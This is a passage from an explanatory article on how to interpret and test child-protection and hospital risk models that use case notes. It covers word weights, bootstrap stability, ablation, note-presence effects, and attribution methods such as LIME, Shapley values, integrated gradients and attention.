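Of the children with "treatment" in their notes, 33% entered care, compared with 15% of the others. In a logistic regression with "treatment" as its only input, the word's weight is about +1.0. Once "heroin" is added, the weight for "treatment" becomes about −0.8, because children with "treatment" in their notes were less likely to enter care both among those with "heroin" in their notes and among those without it. Both weights are correct for their own models. An auditor can correctly find that children with "treatment" in their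 notes get higher scores on average, even if a parent is correctly told that the word lowered their child's score.

Some inputs get a large weight even though they are unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call them suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a model may give age a weight to correct the blood pressure reading.

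*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces the problem to two inputs. The first is a useful signal plus noise, and the second is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are +1 and −1, even though the second input doesn't predict the outcome by itself.

Case notes could easily produce this pattern. Suppose some caseworkers routinely write "no marks" after a visit and others don't, and the habit has nothing to do with risk. The count for "marks" then includes both real injuries and routine remarks, while the count for "no marks" includes only the routine remarks. A model can recover the number of real injuries by giving "marks" a weight of +1 and "no marks" a weight of −1. The negative weight only subtracts the routine remarks from the count for "marks", but someone reading the weights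 might conclude that "no marks" is a sign of safety.

One remedy is to report how strongly each input varies with the model's output, instead of its weight. Haufe and colleagues proposed this in 2014, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that in a simple two-input case this measure gives the suppressor no importance. In the example above, "no marks" would get zero. The measure is useful to an auditor who wants to know what high-scoring families have in common. It would mislead a caseworker checking how a score was calculated, because deleting "no marks" from a child's input would change the score.

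*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The paper is right that it is a mistake to read each weight as a finding about its word, as people often do. But linear models are still easy to interpret if that means checking how a model calculated a score.

### Refitting the model to test its weights

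Weights for rare words are especially sensitive to the outcomes of individual children. If four of the ten children with "crib" in their notes entered care, the log-odds for that group (the scale on which the model adds up its weights) are −0.41. If only three had entered care, the log-odds would be −0.85. If the word appeared in the notes of 1,000 children and 400 entered care, one fewer child in care would change the log-odds by only about 0.004.

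"Odwodnienie" (dehydration) has the third-largest positive weight in the Polish model for intensive care or death, but it occurs in only 46 notes. About 0.3% of all patients had that outcome. Even if the dehydrated patients had ten times the average risk, only one or two of them would be expected to have it, so a single patient could noticeably change the weight. The L2 penalty limits this effect by pulling poorly supported weights toward zero. But rare words have high TF-IDF values, so even a modest weight can produce a large contribution.

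Developers can measure this fragility with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the training cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. They then refit the model, record the weights and repeat the process a few hundred times. With child protection data, it makes sense to draw whole families, because siblings often share notes. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

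| Word | Original weight | Middle 90% of refits | Refits with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| heroin | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.8 | 100% |
| custody | +1.2 | +0.3 to +1.9 | 98% |
| crib | +1.4 | −0.9 to +2.6 | 78% |

On a list of original weights, "crib" would rank above "custody", but after the bootstrap a careful developer wouldn't claim to know even whether "crib" raises or lowers the predicted risk. The refits can also show weight shifting between words. For example, "heroin" and "needles" might have weights of 1.3 and 0.2 in one refit and 0.4 and 1.1 in the next. Their separate weights are then unreliable, but the sum is 1.5 both times, so it would be better to report them as a group.

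The same approach works for lists of top features. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) points out that any such list depends on the sample, and uses stability selection, which counts how often each feature is selected across many resamples. The counts can be low. Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, used LASSO to pick predictors of survival from 70 genes in 144 breast cancer patients, and it picked four. They then simulated new outcomes for the same patients 500 times and repeated the selection each time. LASSO picked the most stable of the four genes again in 78.4% of the runs and the least stable in 48.6%. It picked exactly the same four genes in only 0.6%.

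A county has far more children than this study had patients, but also far more candidate words. Field and colleagues had more words to choose from than training cases with any text. They refit their models on 100 bootstrap samples, and the hybrid forest's AUC had a standard error of only 0.0002. This is good evidence that the forest's accuracy is stable, but not that its choice of words is, because a model can swap "heroin" for "needles" with almost no loss of accuracy. Field and colleagues don't report how often each word made the shortlist. The Polish study's bootstrap intervals don't test the stability of its word weights either, because the researchers resampled patients without refitting the model.

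Some weights are more stable. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) refitted linear models on 100 random splits of several education datasets. In each of three datasets, nearly all of the ten largest weights kept the same sign in every split, and the few exceptions flipped in 2% to 4% of splits. But these were mostly strong predictors, and each refit used 80% of the data, so any two refits shared most of their cases. It is much harder to get a stable weight for a word that appears in 46 notes.

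More resampling can't produce a definitive ranking of words that are truly interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues proved that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking can match every model, stay the same across refits and put every pair in order. The core of the proof is that if one refit relies more on "heroin" and another relies more on "needles", any fixed order is wrong for one of the refits. The practical solution is to report the words as tied.

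### The model that chose the words

All of this assumes that the weights come from the model that produced the score. In the child protection study, the logistic regression only chose the words, and a random forest produced the scores. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, so the logistic regression's weights are not a faithful explanation of the forest's scores, even if every weight is stable.

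A small invented tree shows why. Suppose "school" has a weight of −0.8 in the logistic regression, so it lowers every prediction in which it appears. The tree first splits on the child's age, and then on whether the value for "school" is above 0.1:

| Child | "school" at or below 0.1 | "school" above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under one | 20% | 30% |
| One or older | 15% | 10% |

Crossing the threshold for "school" lowers the prediction by five points for an older child but raises it by ten for a baby, perhaps because the baby's notes are about an older sibling who keeps missing school. Values of 0.11 and 0.60 have the same effect because both are above the threshold, whereas in a weighted sum the second would count more than five times as much. No single weight for "school" can describe this tree, let alone the forest, which averages 500 trees.

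The logistic regression was also much weaker. On test cases with notes, its text-only version had an AUC of 0.635, compared with 0.722 for the hybrid forest. Standard software can calculate importance scores from the forest itself, which describe the right model but don't explain Leo's score either. They usually don't indicate whether a word raises or lowers the predicted risk, and each word has a single importance score for all children.

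Importance rankings from tree models can be unstable too. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on posts from online newsgroups, using TF-IDF scores for 1,000 words. The most important word for a post was unstable in 60% of the posts, and the top three were unstable in 91%. The overall ranking for the dataset was much steadier, with only two pairs of words regularly swapping places.

Different models sometimes agree on the most obvious words. In *Ordinal sentiment classification in cancer support forums*, "lose", "die" and "feel" were among the most influential words for a logistic regression, a random forest and another tree ensemble. An auditor could therefore use the logistic regression's list as a rough guide to which words to examine in the forest, but the list would not show how much or in which direction those words moved a particular child's score.

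The county could have avoided this mismatch by using a logistic regression for the final score as well. Field and colleagues tested a hybrid version, which had an AUC of 0.707 on the cases with notes, 0.015 lower than the forest's. Readers could still have misread its word weights in all the ways described above, but those weights would have been the ones used to compute the score.

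## Removing words, notes or all text to see what changes

Unlike word weights, ablation works on any model, including a random forest or a neural network, because the tester only has to remove an input and measure what changes. But there are two ways to remove an input, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters.

### Deleting an input, or retraining without it

Deletion leaves the trained model as it is. The tester takes a word out of one family's notes, runs the same model again and compares the two scores:

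deletion effect = f(x, t) − f(x, t₋w)

Here f is the trained model, x is the family's structured features, t is its notes, and t₋w is the same notes without the word w. In the earlier example, deleting "heroin" from Leo's notes lowered his probability from 40% to 27%, so the deletion effect was 0.13. To test all of a family's notes at once, the tester replaces t with a blank.

Retraining builds a second model that never has the input at all:

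retraining gain = A(f_xt) − A(f_x)

Here f_xt is a hybrid model, f_x is a structured-only model trained from scratch on the same cases, and A is a measure of accuracy on test cases, such as the AUC. The result describes the test cases as a whole and gives no information about Leo.

Deleting an input shows how much a trained model relied on it, while retraining without that input shows what it adds to the information in the other inputs. Suppose a hybrid model relies on the word "probation" in the notes and mostly ignores the juvenile probation field. Deleting the word changes many scores, but retraining without it may not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the field instead.

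When Field and colleagues gave their model all 10,000 words, it made almost no use of the structured features. Deleting those features would have barely changed its predictions, even though they predict removal better than the notes do.

A caseworker or parent who asks about a score needs a deletion test, because it tests the model that produced the score. An agency deciding whether to include notes in a model needs to compare versions trained with and without them.

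### What the notes add to accuracy

Field and colleagues trained random forests with and without notes and averaged the results over 100 refits, so the figures differ slightly from the single-fit ones quoted earlier. The models flagged the riskiest 25% of all test cases:

| Test cases | Measure | Structured-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14,417 | AUC | 0.7577 | 0.7627 |
| All 14,417 | False positive rate | 19.59% | 19.53% |
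| All 14,417 | False negative rate | 43.96% | 43.60% |
| 4,133 with notes | AUC | 0.6983 | 0.7188 |
| 4,133 with notes | False positive rate | 31.78% | 40.34% |
| 4,133 with notes | False negative rate | 40.51% | 29.80% |
| 4,133 with notes | Accuracy | 66.51% | 61.72% |

Across all cases, the notes made very little difference. Among children with notes, the hybrid model ranked cases somewhat better and missed far fewer of the children who later entered care. But it also wrongly flagged many more of the children who stayed home, and this increase was larger for Black children than for White children.

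The drop in accuracy looks worse than it is. About 80% of the children with notes stayed home, so a model that flagged none of them would have been about 80% accurate and completely useless. It is more informative to count the flags. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Flagged by structured-only model | Of whom entered care | Flagged by hybrid model | Of whom entered care |
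|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children with notes | 1,540 | 480 | 1,910 | 570 |
| Children without notes | 2,040 | 680 | 1,670 | 600 |

The number of flags is fixed at a quarter of the cases, so the hybrid model could flag more children with notes only by flagging fewer without them. About 370 flags moved from children without notes to children with notes. Among children who later entered care, the hybrid model flagged about 90 more with notes and about 80 fewer without.

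Adding the notes raised the overall AUC by half a percentage point, but it moved at least a tenth of the flags to different children. An agency that looked only at the AUC might conclude that the notes hardly matter.

The notes predicted poorly on their own. On the test cases with notes, the AUC of the text-only models ranged from 0.587 for the medical-coding network to 0.635 for the logistic regression, compared with about 0.70 for the structured-only models. Adding notes to the structured features raised the AUC by about 0.020 for the random forest but by less than 0.005 for the logistic regression. The hybrid version of RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.666, worse than a random forest using only the structured features.

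In a trial in England, adding text from social work reports improved predictions in some scenarios and made them worse in others. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built models for four local authorities and published the results in September 2020. The models used three to seven years of data to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would escalate to a protection plan. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the researchers built four versions of each model to test the effect of adding the text and of using only historical data.

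The researchers had decided beforehand that a model would need an average precision of 0.65 to count as a success. None of the 24 models reached it, CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports. Average precision is high when the children who have the outcome are near the top of the model's ranking. A random ranking scores about the same as the outcome's frequency, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes, so 0.65 was a demanding target. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong.

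Michael Sanders, who co-wrote the study, told Community Care that he had found quite a large benefit from text in earlier research in a single borough. He thought text was especially vulnerable to change over time, because agencies replace their systems, adopt new ways of working and lose staff. This is plausible, since the notes in the Polish emergency department shrank by half from one month to the next. Field and colleagues drew their training and test cases from the same four years, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last.

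Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, ran a much smaller test with 277 families from an agency in the US Midwest. They predicted whether children in the agency's care programme would return to their birth parents, which happened in more than 80% of cases. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, reduced each family's notes to 19 numbers. The researchers compared these with scores from two standard assessments, one of parenting attitudes (AAPI) and one of family functioning (NCFAS). They trained 14 classifiers in total, including these random forests:

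| Inputs | Accuracy | Share of non-reunified cases identified |
|---|---|---|
| AAPI scores | 86.4% | 16.7% |
| Notes | 70.2% | 35.7% |
| AAPI scores and notes | 84.1% | 0% |
| AAPI scores, NCFAS scores and notes | 80.0% | 0% |

The notes-only model found the largest share of the children who didn't go home, but guessing at random with even odds would have found more, about half. These percentages are based on very few families. They match one out of six for the AAPI scores and five out of 14 for the notes. The two models were also tested on different families, because many families had no AAPI scores. The model that used both AAPI scores and notes missed the one family that the scores alone had identified. The study is too small to show whether notes add anything, and it gives little reason to expect much from either input.

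Newer comparisons using language models come mainly from hospitals. *DeliMF* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted delirium in intensive care from structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory values, and radiology reports from the first 24 hours. The reports were processed with ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text. The AUC was 0.800 with structured data alone, 0.602 with reports alone and 0.803 with both. The 0.003 difference between using both and using structured data alone is no larger than the variation between training runs.

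The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, rose more, from 0.334 to 0.360. The gain was statistically significant among patients with reports but narrowly missed significance among all patients. Replacing ClinicalBERT with Qwen2.5, a newer and larger language model, made almost no difference. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and radiology reports are only part of what hospital staff write, so a stronger model with access to nursing notes might improve predictions more.

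How developers combine the text with the structured data can matter more than the text itself. When Yang and colleagues simply joined the numbers from the reports to those from the structured data, the AUC was 0.784, lower than the structured-only model's. A poor retraining result can therefore mean either that the notes contain nothing useful or that the developers added them badly.

Other hospital studies report gains of a few percent. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), adding notes raised the AUC by 2.5 percentage points, although the text-only model had an AUC of 0.527, barely better than chance. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), physicians' notes improved the AUC by about 2.3% for predicting death and 3.0% for predicting readmission.

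Comparing a model trained with notes to one trained without them can't explain a single prediction, though researchers sometimes use it that way. Yang and colleagues describe a 61-year-old who had fallen and later developed delirium. The structured-only model gave this patient a probability of 0.21, and the hybrid gave 0.56. The radiology report mentioned bleeding around the brain, but the higher score can't be attributed to that phrase, because the two models were trained separately and may also treat the patient's vital signs differently. To find out whether the phrase mattered, the researchers would have to delete it and run the hybrid again.

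### Scores that rise because notes exist

In the child protection study, the hybrid model gave higher scores to children with notes whether or not they later entered care. On a scale from 1 to 20, the average score of those who entered care rose from 14.5 to 15.8 when the researchers added notes. The average for those who stayed home rose more, from 11.2 to 13.2, perhaps partly because their scores had more room to rise.

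This is a note-presence effect, meaning that a score changes because notes exist, regardless of their content. It isn't surprising that a model would learn it, because about 20% of the children with notes in the test data later entered care, compared with about 12% of those without. A forest can separate the two groups without a dedicated field for whether notes exist. If a common word like "mother" is on the word list, a split on whether its value is above zero separates them almost as well.

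The content of the notes must have made some difference too. All 4,133 children in the subset had notes, so having notes can't explain why the hybrid ranked them better than the structured-only model did. The 0.02 improvement in AUC must come from something that varies among these children, such as the words or the amount of text. This reasoning doesn't apply to the error rates, which depend on a threshold shared with the children who had no notes. An agency could shift flags toward families with notes without using the text, by adding a fixed amount to their structured-only scores.

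The structured features already include the number of earlier referrals. This weakens the argument that the effect is justified because recent contact with the agency is relevant to risk and a screener would want to know about it. Notes exist because the agency has dealt with the family before. If notes raise the score, the agency is more likely to investigate the family again, which produces more notes. Field and colleagues warn that adding text could encourage repeated investigations in this way.

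A list of influential words can mislead if any note at all would have raised a child's score. The list may still attribute the increase to "mother" or "called", and a parent could waste a lot of time disputing the wording.

The existence of a record can itself indicate a patient's risk, because doctors order more tests and write more about patients who worry them. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) studied 20,000 patients whose records could include structured data, discharge summaries, radiology reports and chest X-rays. Of the patients with all four, 20.7% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others.

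Liang and colleagues deliberately used this clue by giving their model a list of which records each patient had, and using it to adjust how much each type of record counted. This raised the AUC by about 0.03 for each of three outcomes. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of having notes, because the step also changed how the model combined the records, and the list covered X-rays as well as notes. But that effect is easier to examine in a model that takes the presence of notes as an explicit input than in one that infers it from the word "mother".

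As a control, developers can also train a third model on the structured features plus one yes-or-no field for whether the child has notes. If this model performed almost as well as the hybrid, the agency would gain little from the text itself.

### Real, blank, neutral and borrowed notes

Retraining with a yes-or-no field describes a whole population. To separate presence from content for one child, a tester can keep the hybrid model and the child's structured features fixed and run the model four times: with the real notes, with a blank, with neutral notes, and with notes from other families. Here are three invented sets of results:

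| Notes given to the model | Presence only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Blank | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neutral notes | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Other families' notes (average) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The presence effect is the neutral score minus the blank score, and the content effect is the real score minus the neutral score. In the last column, having notes adds 0.10 to the score and their content adds another 0.15. If all four scores are equal, replacing the notes does not change this child's score.

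The two effects can also have opposite signs. Suppose the score is 0.25 with the real notes, 0.20 with a blank and 0.30 with neutral notes. Having notes at all raises the score by 0.10, and what the caseworker wrote lowers it by 0.05. An agency that compared only the real notes with a blank could truthfully tell the parents that the notes raised the score by 0.05, but it would miss that what the caseworker wrote lowered it.

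Swapping in other families' notes can help to show whether the details of this case affect the score. If the borrowed notes give about the same average score as the real ones, while neutral notes give a lower one, the model may be responding to the ordinary language of casework, such as "allegation" or "safety plan". Or the real notes may be about as worrying as the average family's. The tester can check which by looking at the score from each swap instead of the average. If the score is nearly the same whichever family the notes come from, the details have little influence.

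Machine-learning researchers use swaps like this to measure how much a model relies on one type of input. *Perceptual Score* (2021) shuffles one type, such as images, among the test cases and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that shuffling creates combinations distributed differently from the original data. It also notes that swaps between cases with the same outcome can cancel out swaps between cases with different outcomes, so it scores the two kinds separately. In child protection, a tester could give a child who stayed home the notes of another child who stayed home, and then those of a child who entered care. If the model uses content relevant to removal, the second swap should usually raise the risk score more.

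Suitable replacement notes are hard to find. Borrowed notes should come from a family with similar structured features, because notes about a teenager's truancy make no sense in a baby's file. Neutral notes are difficult to write because routine details can affect the score. For example, a model might have learned that parents who don't answer the phone are at higher risk of losing their children, so a note saying that the caseworker called and left a voicemail could raise the score. A note's length also matters, because of TF-IDF rescaling. It is safer to use several routine notes of about the same length as the real ones and report the range of scores.

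Even replacing all the notes with a blank can give a model an unrealistic input. Most of the main hybrid model's training cases had no usable notes, so blanks were common in its training data. But when Field and colleagues trained separate models on notes from the current investigation, 28,340 of the 28,769 training cases had notes. With so few blanks in training, such a model's score for a blank may not be meaningful.

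### When deleting a word changes nothing

Suppose a model gives a child a probability of 0.2 if the notes mention neither "relapse" nor "heroin", and 0.6 if they mention either word or both. A tree can do this with two splits. The child's notes contain both words, and the tester deletes them one at a time and then together:

| Words left in the notes | Probability | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
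| "relapse" and "heroin" | 0.6 | |
| "heroin" only | 0.6 | 0 |
| "relapse" only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Together, the two words account for two-thirds of the child's probability. Deleting only one has little or no effect because the remaining word has nearly the same effect as both, so single deletions wrongly make each word seem unimportant.

If the model raises the probability only when both words are present, deleting them one at a time overstates their combined effect instead. Deleting either word lowers the probability by 0.4, so the two effects add up to 0.8, which is twice the change from deleting both and more than the child's whole probability.

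Deleting words one at a time can understate their combined effect even in a logistic regression, if the results are given as probabilities. Suppose four words each add 1 to a child's total and everything else adds up to zero. The total of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%. Deleting one word lowers the probability only to 95%, but deleting all four lowers it to 50%. The four contributions add up exactly on the scale of the total, so for this kind of model it is better to report them on that scale.

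The obvious remedy is to delete words in groups, but there are too many groups to test. Maya's short note contains 24 different words after the earlier cleaning steps, which makes 276 pairs and nearly 17 million possible combinations. A tester can group words by meaning, such as by deleting every word about drugs at once, but the result then depends on which words the tester thinks belong together. Some attribution methods average over many different deletions and would give "relapse" and "heroin" 0.2 each.

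A check that takes less computation is to also run the test in reverse, starting without either word and adding one at a time. In this example, adding "relapse" alone raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. If deleting a word has no effect but adding it has a large one, the notes probably contain a substitute for it.

Caseworkers may repeat what earlier notes say, so the same information can appear in several case notes. If a false accusation appears in five notes, deleting one may not change the score. A parent who gets that note corrected could then be told that the note never affected the score, which would be misleading because the accusation may still affect the score through the other four.

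Notes can also repeat the structured features. *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data* (2022) compared different kinds of notes from intensive care. Nurses' notes and radiology reports improved predictions, but doctors' notes, which often summarize the structured record, didn't. The comparison involved retraining, so a hybrid model could still rely heavily on the doctors' summaries, and an error in one could change a patient's score.

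### Notes with holes in them

Deletion also creates text that nobody would write. Deleting "denied" from the caseworker's sentence "M denied this" leaves "M this", and a neural network trained on real notes may never have seen anything like it. If the score changes, the tester can't tell whether the network had been using the denial or is reacting to the broken sentence.

Deleting a word sometimes leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. For example, deleting "no" from "Maya had no marks" gives "Maya had marks". If the score then jumps, the tester has learned how the model responds to a report of marks on a child, not how it would respond if the caseworker hadn't mentioned marks. To test the latter, it makes more sense to delete the whole sentence.

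Deleting a word from a bag of words can leave an unusual set of counts, such as "hearing" and "judge" without "court", even though there is no grammar to break. The same problem affects scores that measure an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the words it ranks highest.

Masking replaces the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, which keeps the other words in position and marks that something is missing. RoBERTa can partly handle placeholders because it was trained to predict hidden words, and Field and colleagues continued that training on the county's notes. But developers usually train the final risk prediction on complete notes, so the part of the model that produces the score hasn't been trained on placeholders. Developers can fix this by also hiding random words during the final training.

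Infilling replaces the word with others that could plausibly stand in its place. A language model suggests the replacements, and the tester averages the scores, giving likelier words more weight:

infilling effect = f(x, t) − Σ p(v) · f(x, t with v in place of w)

Here p(v) is the probability that the language model assigns to the replacement v. Suppose Maya's score is 0.60 and the tester wants to know the effect of "hit" in "paramour hit M". The language model suggests these words (all the numbers are invented):

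| Replacement | Probability | Maya's score |
|---|---|---|
| hit | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| called | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| left | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The average score is 0.49, so the effect of "hit" is 0.11. But half of the weight in that average comes from putting "hit" back. If the tester excludes "hit" from the replacements, the average falls to 0.38 and the effect doubles to 0.22. Synonyms such as "struck" also shrink the measured effect, because they would keep the score high. The notes now read naturally, but the measured effect depends on which language model filled the gap and which words the tester allowed. A language model trained mostly on news stories might give violent words a higher probability after "paramour" than one trained on case notes.

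Retraining also avoids unnatural inputs. If the developers delete "heroin" from every note and train a new model, notes without the word are normal for that model. They can do the same for a group of words, such as all drug names. Retraining is quick for a forest but can take a lot of computation for a large neural network, and repeating it for each of 1,000 words would usually be impractical. No retraining test can show how much the original model relied on "heroin".

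As a compromise, developers can train a single model while deleting random words and whole notes from its training data. Because the model has been trained on text with gaps, a tester can later delete words from its input with less risk of getting a meaningless score. Training this way may change the model's accuracy and scores, so the agency has to use that same model for its decisions.

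## Word-by-word explanations of neural networks and language models

Software can explain a neural network's score to a caseworker by highlighting words in the notes. Each highlight represents an attribution, a number meant to show how much one input mattered to one prediction. Attributions can be computed by deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes. In the earlier example, a child's probability was 0.6 if the notes mentioned "relapse", "heroin" or both, and 0.2 otherwise. When the notes mentioned both, deleting either word left the probability at 0.6, so each word got an attribution of zero.

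LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and attention weights are the best-known alternatives. They often highlight different words in the same note because they make different assumptions about what it means for a word to matter.

### Trying many versions of the note

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model with a weighted sum that only has to work for one note. The software makes hundreds of copies of the note, deletes a different random set of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which words are still there, with more weight on copies that are close to the original. Leaving out a small penalty on large values, the formula given by Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, finds the attributions φ that minimize:

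Σ π(z) · (f(z) − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φₘzₘ)²

For each copy, each of z₁ to zₘ is 1 if its word remains and 0 if it was deleted, f(z) is the model's score, and π(z) is the copy's weight.

If "relapse" and "heroin" are the only words that can be deleted, there are four possible copies of the note. LIME gives each word 0.2 if all four copies count equally, but only 0.08 if each one-word copy counts half as much as the original and the empty copy counts a tenth as much. The scores differ for the same model and note only because the developer's definition of "close" has changed.

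Shapley values don't need that definition. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words, and the payoff is the difference between the score with the real note and the score with a blank. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

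φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and n is the number of words in the note. The fraction is the chance that exactly the words in S come before word i if someone adds all the words to a blank note in random order. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score at the moment when the word goes in:

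| Order | "relapse" adds | "heroin" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "relapse" first | 0.4 | 0 |
| "heroin" first | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between the model's outputs for the real note and the blank. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which is one reason they are popular.

If the model instead raises the probability to 0.6 only when both words are present, the first word adds nothing and the second adds 0.4, so each word again gets 0.2. A parent who sees two equal highlights can't tell whether correcting one of the words would leave the score unchanged or remove the entire increase. Four runs of the model can distinguish these cases. The score with both words, minus the two scores with one word each, plus the score with neither, is −0.4 if either word is enough and +0.4 if both are needed. Delaunay tested this on models that had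 to follow known rules, and the sign was correct in at least 98% of cases.

An exact calculation needs every combination of words, far too many even for Maya's short note. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, estimates the values from a sample of perhaps 500 copies of the note, using LIME's regression with weights derived from the Shapley formula. The weighted sum it produces can approximate the model very poorly. In one of Delaunay's tests, on short pairs of sentences, it typically captured only about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities. The Shapley values can still be correct averages, but they are not a reliable way to predict what would happen if particular words were missing.

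Starting the comparison from a blank note causes another problem when the model has a note-presence effect. Suppose a child scores 0.20 with a blank note and 0.35 with any notes. The Shapley values must add up to the difference of 0.15, so each of 24 words gets about 0.006, and together the words appear to explain an increase that came only from the presence of notes. If the comparison starts from neutral notes instead, each word gets zero. Delaunay suggests neutral text as a future improvement, mainly because it would make the shortened copies look more natural.

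### Following the gradient

Developers with access to a neural network's internals can use its gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Like single deletions, the plain gradient fails on "relapse" and "heroin" because when one word is fully present, a small change to the other doesn't change the score.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a blank note, and moving gradually to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way:

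IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the real input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. As a toy version, let r and h be the amounts of "relapse" and "heroin", and let the score be 0.2 + 0.4(r + h − rh). This gives 0.2 for a blank and 0.6 for either word or both. The gradient for "relapse" is 0.4(1 − h), which falls from 0.4 at the blank to 0 at the full note. The average is 0.2, the same as the Shapley value. (In larger models the two methods usually differ.)

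Because a real note can't contain half of "heroin", the software blends the tokens' embeddings and adds up the results for each token. The method therefore assumes that the network's behavior on these blends, which match no real text, is informative about the note.

A word's attribution also depends on the baseline, which is the input the note is compared with. Common choices are zeros or the embedding of a padding token, which fills unused space in the input. If the baseline were another family's note with "heroin" in the same position, the word would get an attribution of zero, because it can't explain why the two notes scored differently. Each attribution is correct for its baseline, but a highlighted page seldom shows which baseline was used.

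Integrated gradients also doesn't work on a random forest like the one in Field and colleagues' study. A forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME and Shapley values work on any model the developer can run.

### The argument over attention

Networks such as RoBERTa calculate attention weights as part of every prediction. For each token, the network assigns the tokens in the text weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those tokens. Displaying the weights takes no extra computation, but they may not measure each token's importance to the prediction.

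That assumes a token with more weight has more influence, but its influence also depends on the value that the weight multiplies. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, while "heroin" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. "The" then contributes 0.07 to the total and "heroin" contributes 0.4. A large network also repeats this calculation many times in each layer, so someone has to decide which weights to show.

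In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often agreed poorly with word importance measured by gradients or by deleting single words. They also found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had constructed those weights separately for each text instead of training a model that would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. This is fair, but a parent shown one set of highlights would reasonably take it to be the explanation.

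Researchers have since combined attention with gradients, which restores some information about what each token contributes. They can measure whether this works.

### Faithful or just plausible

An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Researchers often measure this by comparing the highlighted words with words that people marked as relevant. Faithfulness is about the model instead, and the usual tests delete the words that an explanation ranks highest, or everything except those words:

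comprehensiveness = f(whole note) − f(note without the top words)

sufficiency = f(whole note) − f(only the top words)

Suppose Maya's score is 0.60. It falls to 0.35 when the tester deletes the three highest-ranked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. It falls to 0.52 when the tester keeps only those three words, so sufficiency is 0.08. Despite the name, a good explanation has low sufficiency, because the top words alone should nearly reproduce the score. A deletion curve shows the score as the tester removes words one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The curve should drop quickly, and it is useful to compare it with a curve for words removed in random order.

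These tests check whether a ranking finds words the model depends on, but they don't show that the individual numbers are right. Like ablation, they also have the problem of running the model on unnatural text. But they can identify faithful explanations that a plausibility test would miss because they look implausible. For example, if a model relied on a family's surname, a faithful explanation would highlight the surname, and an auditor would want to see that.

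Fan and colleagues compared six attribution methods with random highlighting on hospital records. They predicted death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes, using up to three kinds of network for each, and ranked the methods by combining comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP beat random highlighting in all nine combinations of task and network, while LIME did worse than random highlighting in three. A method that combines attention with gradients beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where both applied, and ran about 15 times faster. This is good evidence for the combined method, but the study didn't test plain attention weights. The records were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, so the ranking may be different for notes.

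The researchers recommend against LIME and KernelSHAP partly because both methods are slow. KernelSHAP would need about 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data, which matters to an auditor who wants to look at everyone. But that is about eight seconds per patient, which is fast enough for a caseworker asking about one family.

### Four explanations of one stroke

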